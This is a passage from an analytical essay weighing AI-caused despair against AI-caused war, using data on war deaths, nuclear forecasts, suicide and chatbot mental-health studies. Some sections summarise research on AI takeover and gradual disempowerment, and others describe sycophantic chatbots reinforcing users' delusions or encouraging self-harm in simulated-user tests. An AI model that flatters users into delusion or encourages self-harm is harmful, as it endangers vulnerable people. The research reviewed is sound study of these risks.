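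The experiments are more informative about AI as an adviser. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once will get a fluent recommendation with reasons attached, and may not know that asking again could have produced the opposite advice. This inconsistency is a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear planning, but it is only weak evidence that they will cause a war.

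### Why the largest wars matter most

Most wars between states kill far fewer people than the worst ones. The median war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). These figures leave out most civilian deaths, which is why the one for the Second World War is so far below the total of 73 million.

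In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting, proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. The probability of a war that kills x people would then be proportional to x^−α, where α is a constant. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The law fits well for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with a best estimate for α of 1.53 ± 0.07.

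That exponent describes the density, meaning how common wars of one particular size are. The exponent for all wars of at least a given size is one lower, or 0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 30 percent as frequent (10^−0.53 ≈ 0.30).

Suppose there are 100 wars that each kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. The law predicts about 30 that each kill between 100,000 and a million, and about nine that each kill between one million and ten million. With each step up in size, wars are about 30 percent as common but ten times as deadly, so total deaths roughly triple. If the wars in the smallest class kill 3 million people in total, those in the next class kill about 9 million and those in the largest about 26 million.

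This holds even if the exponent is slightly off. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars. At 1.7, wars ten times as deadly would be a fifth as common, so each tenfold size class would add twice as many deaths as the one below it. Large wars stop dominating total deaths only if the exponent reaches 2.

To show how strange such a distribution is, Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone estimating the average height from a few hundred passers-by would almost certainly get it badly wrong. Someone who judges the danger of war by the wars of an ordinary decade makes the same mistake.

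Clauset and colleagues also studied how some wars become so large, using yearly changes in battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. The largest wars reached their size mainly by escalating, and neither a long duration nor a fierce start could explain it. A tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they were very large. Wars between states seem to remain at risk of escalating, although the data include few of them.

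If AI makes wars more likely to escalate, that would be its most damaging effect, because escalation compounds. A war that kills 10,000 people a year for four years kills 40,000, but if the annual toll doubles each year, it kills 150,000. A technology could therefore greatly increase deaths without changing the number of wars.

### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that violence, including war, has declined over time. Large wars have been less common since 1945. Among wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths, Clauset counts ten that began between 1914 and 1939, but only five that began between 1940 and 2003.

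Luck could explain the change. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war stayed constant, and 62 percent of them contained a stretch of 64 years at least as quiet as the one after 1940. The quiet would have to last about another 100 years before it counted as statistical evidence of a safer world. If the risk has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent in any century.

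Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They find no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years. Their data have such a heavy tail that the average death toll appears to be infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. They therefore use a formula that hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars but stretches the scale near that limit, estimate the tail on the stretched scale, and convert the result back. They estimate that the true average is at least one and a half times the average of recorded wars, because the worst possible wars haven't happened.

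The two sides also disagree about whether to count total deaths or deaths per person. Pinker adjusts the death tolls of past wars for the size of the world's population, which makes a medieval massacre look enormous by modern standards. Clauset objects that because the population has grown so fast, this adjustment nearly always produces a decline, even if wars themselves haven't changed. Deaths per person is the right measure for estimating an individual's chance of dying in a war. Either measure works for comparing war with despair, as long as the same one is used for suicides.

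The risk of large wars may have fallen since 1945 even though researchers have not found a decline. Clauset accepts this and rules out only a dramatic fall. Cirillo goes further in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, where he writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. It would be fairer to say that they mean very little. Nuclear weapons and trade might have made large wars rarer, but the record is too short to tell.

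### What forecasters expect

Researchers can't determine from past wars how likely a nuclear war is now, so they have asked people to estimate it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster said 1 percent. A sample of the American public said 10 percent.

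The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in that study, had asked about larger disasters in a 2022 tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the tournament's results for engineered pathogens. The table's first row comes from the 2024 survey, and the other rows come from the tournament.

| Outcome | Horizon | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
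| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |

For pathogens, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about four for catastrophe and about a hundred for extinction, the outcome some people give the most weight. Their past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and those questions were only about the near term. Superforecasters, however, came closest to the result of the laboratory trial, and virologists were furthest off.

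The nuclear forecasts are somewhat inconsistent. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, a different group gave only a 1 percent chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. The second event should be more likely, because any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, also kills 10 million. The first forecast covers five more years, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. These forecasts are probably precise enough to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but not from a 2 percent risk.

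The forecasts also don't isolate the risk from AI. Participants who worried more mentioned new military technologies, but they also mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons, conflicts involving nuclear powers and the weakening of arms control. The experts thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Even if the 5 percent is right, AI accounts for an unknown part of it.

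Expected deaths from nuclear war depend mostly on how large the war would be. If every nuclear war killed exactly 10 million people, a 5 percent chance of one over twenty years would mean 25,000 expected deaths a year. If death tolls instead follow Richardson's law with an exponent of 1.5, the average toll is the square root of the smallest possible toll multiplied by the largest. With a smallest toll of 10 million and a largest of one billion, the average is 100 million deaths per war, or 250,000 expected deaths a year. If the worst war could kill all eight billion people alive, the average rises to about 280 million per war, or 700,000 expected deaths a year, which is close to the number of people who now die by suicide each year.

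Nobody has data on wars of that size, so this is only an illustration. At the superforecasters' 1 percent, each yearly figure would be a fifth as large. Still, with the forecast held at 5 percent, changing an assumption about the very worst wars changed the answer by a factor of nearly thirty.

### Eight decades without a nuclear war

The main reply is that deterrence works. No nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even during the Cuban missile crisis and several wars that a nuclear-armed state was losing. A government that expects retaliation has a very strong reason not to attack. Many of the less worried participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues cited deterrence, along with better safety mechanisms and their belief that most nuclear states will act rationally.

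The eighty-year record without nuclear war rules out some of the most pessimistic estimates of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 percent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 1 percent a year the chance of avoiding one is about 45 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year it is about 92 percent. The record is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, so someone who started with an estimate of about 1 percent has little reason to abandon it.

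The difference matters because small yearly risks add up. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares nuclear risk to frequent flying, where a rare delay becomes likely over enough flights. A yearly risk of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in a century, compared with under 10 percent for a yearly risk of 0.1 percent.

Payne suggests that "survivorship bias" may make the taboo on nuclear weapons look stronger than it is, since every crisis on record ended without their use. This bias applies most clearly to wars that would leave nobody to study them, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors who would have recorded the war. The small number of serious crises is a larger problem for judging the taboo's strength from the record.

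In one of those crises, peace depended on who happened to be aboard a submarine. In October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its crew had no radio contact and didn't know whether a war had begun. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and the political officer both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine there, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was also on board and talked the captain out of it.

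Deterrence had little to do with stopping the launch, though its supporters can argue that the safeguards worked, since somebody did stop it. The captain thought he might already be at war, and the threat of retaliation can't deter someone who believes he is the one retaliating. It also doesn't deter a cult that wants the world to end, or help a victim who can't tell who attacked.

The nuclear balance is changing too. Deterrence developed mainly between two large arsenals. SIPRI reports that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, although even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile today. Deterrence may well hold among three large powers, and it may hold when machines do much of the monitoring and advising. But the past eighty years are weak evidence that it will, because officers such as Petrov and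 Arkhipov could still stop to think.

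## The argument that the two dangers cannot be separated

Some researchers expect AI to cause many harms at once, each of which makes the others worse. On their account, a war in 2040 might be the last stage of a breakdown that began with lost jobs and fake videos. The arguments for despair and for war both assume that these dangers are separate and that one must be larger. If the dangers are instead parts of the same breakdown, asking which is larger may make little sense.

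### How smaller harms could become a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk comes from a single event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that interact and weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

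Her main example is a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate, so order doesn't return. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

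Anyone counting the dead in this story would probably attribute many of them to war, even though most of what went wrong happened in peacetime. But the story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of the steps are. The final shock, a blackout across three continents, would also do terrible damage to a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed.

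One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example, because most of those economies recovered within a few years.

Adam Bales, at Oxford, develops a similar idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, together they will do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the total damage could be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

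The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for protection have less reason to fix anything, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone to agree on what the problem is. A new disease would therefore kill more people in a country already struggling with these problems than it would have killed there a decade earlier.

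Bales aims to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He concentrates on cases in which harms make each other worse, but acknowledges that they can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents later harm. His three main routes to catastrophe are extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control, and an AI takeover. He mentions nuclear war only in a footnote, as something a weakened society might be less able to avoid.

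Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, look for a cause that many of these harms share. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil needs its citizens less and tends to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in a similar position.

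This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that refuses to automate its army may fear falling behind. Measures that protect people can also weaken them. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money to live on, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future through changes like these.

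Disempowerment differs from emotional harm, since people might stay rich and well entertained while losing influence. But it could plausibly lead to both despair and war. People nobody needs may lose their sense of purpose, and a government that can fight without soldiers has one less reason to avoid war. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal guess is a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. He names armed conflict as one way this could happen, so a war could be part of a gradual decline.

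*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early evidence about individuals from real conversations with AI assistants. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. Others treated the assistant as an authority. Among conversations that users had rated, those with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. This evidence does not show that companies or governments have come to need people less.

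Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without much opposition, whereas real people notice and organise. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but he doesn't expect a peaceful alternative. He thinks people could come into serious conflict over AI merely because they expect it to transform society, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

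### From distrust to war

Lanier's fear that people will lose the ability to understand one another could be partly a fear of war. To avoid a war, leaders have to judge what the other side intends and persuade their own public to accept a compromise. Suppose a video shows soldiers from a neighbouring country killing civilians at the border. The neighbour says the video is fake, and the president suspects that this is true, but her voters no longer believe the neighbour's denials. They are furious, and she will look weak if she waits for proof. If both countries had a news source they trusted, she might have had another week to find out whether the video was real.

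This is a reasonable account of how distrust could contribute to a war, but neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales has data on how often it does. Governments have also started many wars without fake videos. Automated retaliation and the other routes from AI to war that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could lead to war even in a society whose citizens trusted each other completely.

Despair could make war less likely, because people who are severely depressed or spend their days with a virtual companion seem unlikely to join an army or demand an invasion. If emotional harm does raise the risk of war, it probably does so by increasing distrust and anger, so more depression wouldn't necessarily mean more war.

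### What war does to mental health

There is much better evidence that war causes emotional harm. *New WHO prevalence estimates of mental disorders in conflict settings* (Charlson, van Ommeren and colleagues, 2019), the source of WHO's current estimates, updated an earlier review by searching medical databases and government reports for studies published between 2000 and August 2017. Combining the studies, it estimated that about 22 percent of people in areas affected by conflict had at least one of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia at any given time. About 5 percent had a severe disorder.

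For comparison, the GBD collaborators' worldwide count for 2023 is about 14 percent of the population. It includes more kinds of disorder than Charlson and colleagues' estimate, so the true gap is probably wider than eight percentage points.

The studies behind the average had widely different results. *The Mental Health Costs of Armed Conflicts*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one in which estimates of depression among survivors of wartime sexual violence ranged from 8.8 to 76.5 percent. The survivors had been through different things, and the researchers had used different questionnaires and samples.

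Surveys that question the same people before and after an attack avoid some of these problems. A team led by Levi-Belz surveyed 710 Israelis six or seven weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and again five or six weeks after it. The share with probable PTSD rose from 16.2 to 29.8 percent, and the share with depression from 31.3 to 44.8 percent, according to *Israeli mental health in the aftermath of the October 7 terrorist attack*. The second survey came too soon to show how much of the increase would last.

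*Mental Health of Residents of Ukraine Exposed to the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports on 14,140 people. The share who felt helpless rose from 6.55 percent in December 2021 to 17.1 percent in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The share with suicidal thoughts rose from 0.55 to 1.7 percent, but this increase is harder to interpret because the figure had already reached 1.03 percent in December 2019. Among adolescents in the region where fighting began in 2014, about one in three reported suicidal thoughts or attempts, according to the University of Turku's *Increased risk for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adolescents*.

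### War and suicide

In many wars, fewer people die by suicide even though there is much more distress. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim noticed this in 1897. He thought people were less likely to take their own lives when they had strong ties to a group, and that "great popular wars" strengthen those ties by giving everyone a common purpose.

In *Revisiting suicide rate during wartime*, Aida (2020) tested the idea on the civil war in Sri Lanka, which lasted from 1983 to 2009. Because suicide rates might have changed even without the war, Aida compared the districts claimed by the Tamil Tigers, the rebel army, with the rest of the country. In the contested districts, the average suicide rate fell from 27.5 per 100,000 before the war to 16.5 in its last decade. Elsewhere it rose from 20.6 to 25.2. After adjusting for other differences, Aida estimates that the war reduced suicides in the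 contested districts by 43 to 52 percent.

The data skip the years between 1980 and 2000, so they miss most of the war, and a ceasefire covered several of the years they do include. Some families may also have passed off suicides as war deaths, although the law required a coroner to inspect them. The postwar figures only partly support Durkheim. If solidarity had kept suicides down, they should have risen again when it faded, but the rate in the contested districts barely changed. The gap between the two areas closed mainly because suicides fell elsewhere.

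Even if Aida's estimate is right, the war didn't save lives overall. The estimate amounts to about 120 to 140 fewer suicides a year per million people in the contested districts. Fighting there killed about 24,000 people between 2000 and 2009, going by Aida's incident count and average death toll.

The evidence from other wars is less clear. During the Second World War, suicides fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland once researchers allowed for an existing decline. They also fell in the United States, but falling unemployment may explain that. *Suicides, suicide attempts and suicidal ideation among children and young people* (Silwal, Westerlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of people aged up to 24, only nine of which covered deaths. It found some evidence that suicides fall during wars and no clear pattern afterwards.

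Recent Russian figures offer uncertain support for Durkheim. *Suicide Mortality in the Regions of the Northwestern Federal District* (Rozanov, Semenova and colleagues, 2025) reports that suicides fell from 314 in 2022 to 176 in 2023 in St Petersburg, by 29 percent in the surrounding Leningrad region and by half in Karelia. Rozanov and colleagues suggest that the war in Ukraine brought people together. But national solidarity should also have reached the other seven regions they list, where suicides rose slightly, from 725 to 761 in total. A local change in how officials classify deaths or men leaving for the front could produce the same pattern.

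*The Influence of Military Events as a Social Stress Factor on Suicide Mortality*, a Ukrainian study, found that Ukraine's suicide rate averaged 16.1 per 100,000 between 2014 and 2021, compared with 20.8 in an earlier, calmer period. The war may not be the reason for the drop, because the rate was also falling worldwide. The figures also don't cover the full-scale invasion, which began in 2022.

Some wars likely reduce suicide for a while, though probably by less than the largest reported declines. If a comparison measured emotional harm only by suicides, a war might therefore appear to improve mental health.

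### Counting the same death twice

If despair makes war more likely, some war deaths are also deaths from despair. Bales warns in a footnote against counting such harm twice but gives no rule for avoiding it. A small example with invented numbers shows why a rule matters.

Suppose AI causes despair and distrust that lead to 100,000 excess suicides over ten years and raise the chance of a war that kills 10 million people from 2 percent to 3 percent. Expected war deaths then rise from 200,000 to 300,000, so 100,000 of them are due to the despair and distrust. Adding the suicides gives 400,000 expected deaths in all.

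Preventing the despair and distrust would save 200,000 lives: the 100,000 suicides and the 100,000 extra war deaths. Preventing the war would save 300,000. These figures add up to 500,000, which is 100,000 more than the number of people expected to die, because the extra war deaths appear on both sides. There are several ways to deal with them:

| Rule for the 100,000 shared deaths | Despair | War | Sum |
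|---|---|---|---|
| Assign them to war, which kills the victims | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Assign them to despair, which made the war likelier | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Split them evenly | 150,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 |
| Count them on both sides | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |

War is three times as deadly as despair under the first rule and equally deadly under the second, although the same people die in the same way. Sorting deaths by cause doesn't resolve this difference. It assigned a refugee's suicide to war because the refugee would have lived in peacetime, but by that test the shared deaths here belong to both causes, since preventing either the despair or the war would avoid them.

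Someone deciding what to work on is right to count deaths that either project alone would prevent toward both, because she wants to know how many lives each project would save. Preventing the despair would save 200,000 lives and preventing the war would save 300,000, but she can't add these figures because some of the lives are the same. The figures also depend on what other people do. If someone else has already prevented the despair, preventing the war saves only 200,000 lives.

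The choice of rule doesn't always affect which danger is deadlier. If despair raised the chance of war only from 2 to 2.1 percent, there would be 10,000 shared deaths, and war would be deadlier under every rule. The ranking depends on the rule only when the number of shared deaths is at least as large as the difference between deaths due to despair alone and deaths due to war alone. In the original example, both numbers are 100,000, so the second rule produces a tie.

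Smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects. Doctors can't assign every death to one or the other, but they can still say that smoking kills far more people. Despair and war can likewise be meaningfully compared, although the links between them make the comparison harder. The difficulty depends on the size of the overlap, which nobody has measured.

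### Whether a risk made of everything can guide anyone

One objection to the concept of accumulative risk is that it covers too much to be useful. An official who learns that unemployment, loneliness, disinformation, cyberattacks and war affect one another still doesn't know what to do about them. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that the effects are too complex to track or predict, and replies that recognising the complexity helps people decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they learn, as financial regulators do.

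This is only a partial answer. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to work out which thresholds would signal danger. Financial regulators have far better data than anyone has on trust or loneliness, but most of them failed to foresee the 2008 crisis.

A stronger reply is that people can act on a shared cause without knowing which of its effects would be worst. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route by which AI could cause mass unemployment and leave people unable to afford to live. No single AI system is at fault, so fixing one wouldn't help much. Most of the work would be managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met. An income for people who lose their jobs would probably reduce despair, and might also reduce the anger that a politician could direct at a neighbouring country.

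Bales would concentrate on preventing extreme concentrations of power and on protecting people's ability to think and cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and tracking how much of the economy AI controls. They acknowledge that companies would have a strong incentive to evade these rules, and that countries that followed them might fall behind those that didn't. They also write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

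Many useful measures also affect only one of the dangers. A hotline between two capitals can stop a border clash from becoming a war, and a school counsellor may help a lonely teenager, but neither reduces the other danger. A government that can afford only one of these measures still has to decide which danger matters more.

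## What chatbots do to their users' mental health

The argument that despair is the larger danger assumes that the harm has already begun. Chatbots are the best place to check this, because more than a billion people use them and researchers have followed some users for weeks or months. Chatbots might push a small number of vulnerable people into a crisis, or they might make many ordinary users slightly lonelier or more depressed. Nearly all news stories about chatbot harm describe people in crisis. Mass emotional harm would require an effect on many ordinary users, or far more crises than anyone has found so far.

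### Reported cases

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that journalists link chatbots to suicidal thoughts and behaviour more often than to any other outcome. The review found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Other stories describe people who became paranoid or delusional after long conversations, some of whom went to hospital. Many also describe dependence on the chatbot, but this is the impression of journalists and relatives, and nobody measured it.

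Delusions are the easiest of these harms to explain. If a man tells a friend that he suspects his neighbours are watching him, the friend may look worried, change the subject or phone his sister. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user, may ask what else he has noticed and help him fit the details together. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot picks up the user's wording, tailors its answers to him and keeps agreeing, so that they develop the delusion together. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. But "AI-associated psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis, and the review cautions that case reports can't establish causation.

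Individual cases usually have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot endorsed their delusions. The patient had also taken drugs, and the doctors treated the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the main one.

Some people who now have delusions about chatbots would probably have had delusions about something else. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a sceptical commentary, points out that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving special messages by radio or television. It accepts that chatbots, unlike radio and television, answer the user. A good therapist combines support with gentle challenge, while a model trained to satisfy its users may offer only support.

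Cases like these would exist even if chatbots were harmless. At the world suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. If everyone in the group used a chatbot every week, many of those who died would leave conversations behind, some of them about their despair. The number of cases is weak evidence about whether chatbots cause suicides. The transcripts are more useful because they can show a chatbot encouraging someone to die, which is terrible behavior whether or not it changed what happened.

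### Simulated users

Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them, so they have used simulated users instead. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 write five versions of each case for each of 24 kinds of people, who differed in age, sex and income, producing 2,160 scenarios. In every scenario the user's condition worsens in stages that follow clinical models. In one, a little girl begins by telling a chatbot about her puppy, and a few stages later she calls the chatbot her secret best friend and is too tired to follow her maths lesson.

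Four language models answered these users, and a smaller version of GPT-5 rated each reply by whether it made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37 percent of the replies as harmful. On average, GPT-5 gave helpful replies 87 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Euryale, a model that hobbyists have adapted for role-play and companionship. The models did best with depression and suicide and worst with homicide and addiction. They also handled an open crisis better than the early signs of one.

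The study shows how models reply to people who are getting worse, but not whether the replies make those people worse. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in advance, so the little girl becomes more dependent however wisely the chatbot answers her. GPT-5 also did best, which is a little suspicious because it wrote the test and a related model graded it. Because every scenario was based on a case that had ended badly, the 37 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

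Newer models do much better. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published results for 77 versions of models from several companies, based on more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 percent of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2024 or 2025. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about himself. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult, so these figures also overstate how often such responses occur in ordinary use.

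Even 36 percent would be a dreadful record for a therapist. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* covers a *JAMA Psychiatry* study in which Elaine Shen and colleagues judged that every version of ChatGPT they tested mishandled psychotic messages too often to be acceptable in a clinic. Still, the improvement since 2024 weakens the claim that commercial incentives push companies only towards harm. It also means most published cases involve models that behaved worse than current ones.

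### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can study real conversations at scale. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

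ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates come to 1.2 million people a week for suicidal planning and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 900 million users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and more than a billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The February update did not include new rates. At the old rate for suicidal planning, a billion users would mean 1.5 million people a week, but the rate may well have changed along with the models and their users.

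The figure of 1.2 million users a week could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on whether people plan suicide. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, about 5 percent of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 1.4 percent said they had made a plan. If ChatGPT's 800 million users made plans at the same rate as American adults, about 11 million would do so in a year. If each of them mentioned it to ChatGPT in five or six different weeks, OpenAI would find about 1.2 million in a typical week.

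The real users aren't all like American adults, and nobody knows how often people confide such plans. But the calculation shows that OpenAI's figure is equally compatible with a chatbot that does no harm, some harm or some good. Similarly, nearly everyone who calls a crisis line is in distress, but this doesn't show that crisis lines cause distress.

The figure could also be wrong. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer people in danger. When a condition is rare, even an excellent test produces many false alarms. If 1,000 out of a million users were planning suicide, a test that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake.

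At this scale, even small differences in the replies could affect thousands of people. If one percent of those 1.2 million people received a reply that made matters worse, that would be 12,000 people every week, and a slightly better model could help just as many.

### Surveys and health records

For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 Americans in the spring of 2025. About a tenth used AI every day. Of these daily users, 32 percent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26 percent of everyone else. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, they estimated that the odds of such symptoms were about 30 percent higher for daily users.

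The difference is small for any one person. Daily users scored about one point higher than people who never used AI, on a scale from 0 to 27. People who used it several times a day scored no higher than those who used it once a day, which counts against AI being the cause. The link appeared only for personal use, not for work or school. This could be because intimate conversations with a chatbot are bad for people, but it could equally well be because unhappy people turn to chatbots for comfort. Perlis and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

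Even if AI caused the whole gap of six percentage points among a tenth of adults, it raised the share of all adults with at least moderate depression by only about 0.6 points in 2025, from 25.9 to 26.5 percent. That would still be well over a million Americans and a serious public health problem. The number would grow if more people came to use AI every day, which they presumably have.

Teenagers report much worse experiences. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Only about 60 percent had used a conversational chatbot. If the 14.7 percent is a share of the whole sample, nearly a quarter of users reported this, which is very hard to reconcile with Transluce's results for recent models. Some teenagers may have used badly supervised role-play apps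 or older models, some may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement, and some may not have answered seriously. The same review cites a study that followed young people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. At least part of the link between distress and heavy use therefore comes from distressed people using AI more.

Heavy use could still add to the distress. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because it went with less human contact. The argument for despair describes this same route to dependence. But the link may not be causal, because someone who loses touch with friends for another reason, such as a move or an illness, may both grow unhappier and keep talking to a companion app.

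Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 seriously ill psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The notes suggested that a chatbot had made an illness worse in 38 patients, or about seven in 10,000, most often by strengthening delusions. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

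Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what clinicians had happened to write down. It surely missed many more, but it must have missed good experiences too, and patients whose chatbots helped them are less likely to discuss it with a psychiatrist. The number of such notes rose over time, and Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of chatbots.

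Three raters at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee read the records of patients with psychosis up to April 2026. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 73 patients met the study's criteria. The raters thought a chatbot had contributed to the psychosis in 28 of them, usually by amplifying ideas the patient already had. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which supports the sceptics' point that people's delusions feature whatever technology is around.

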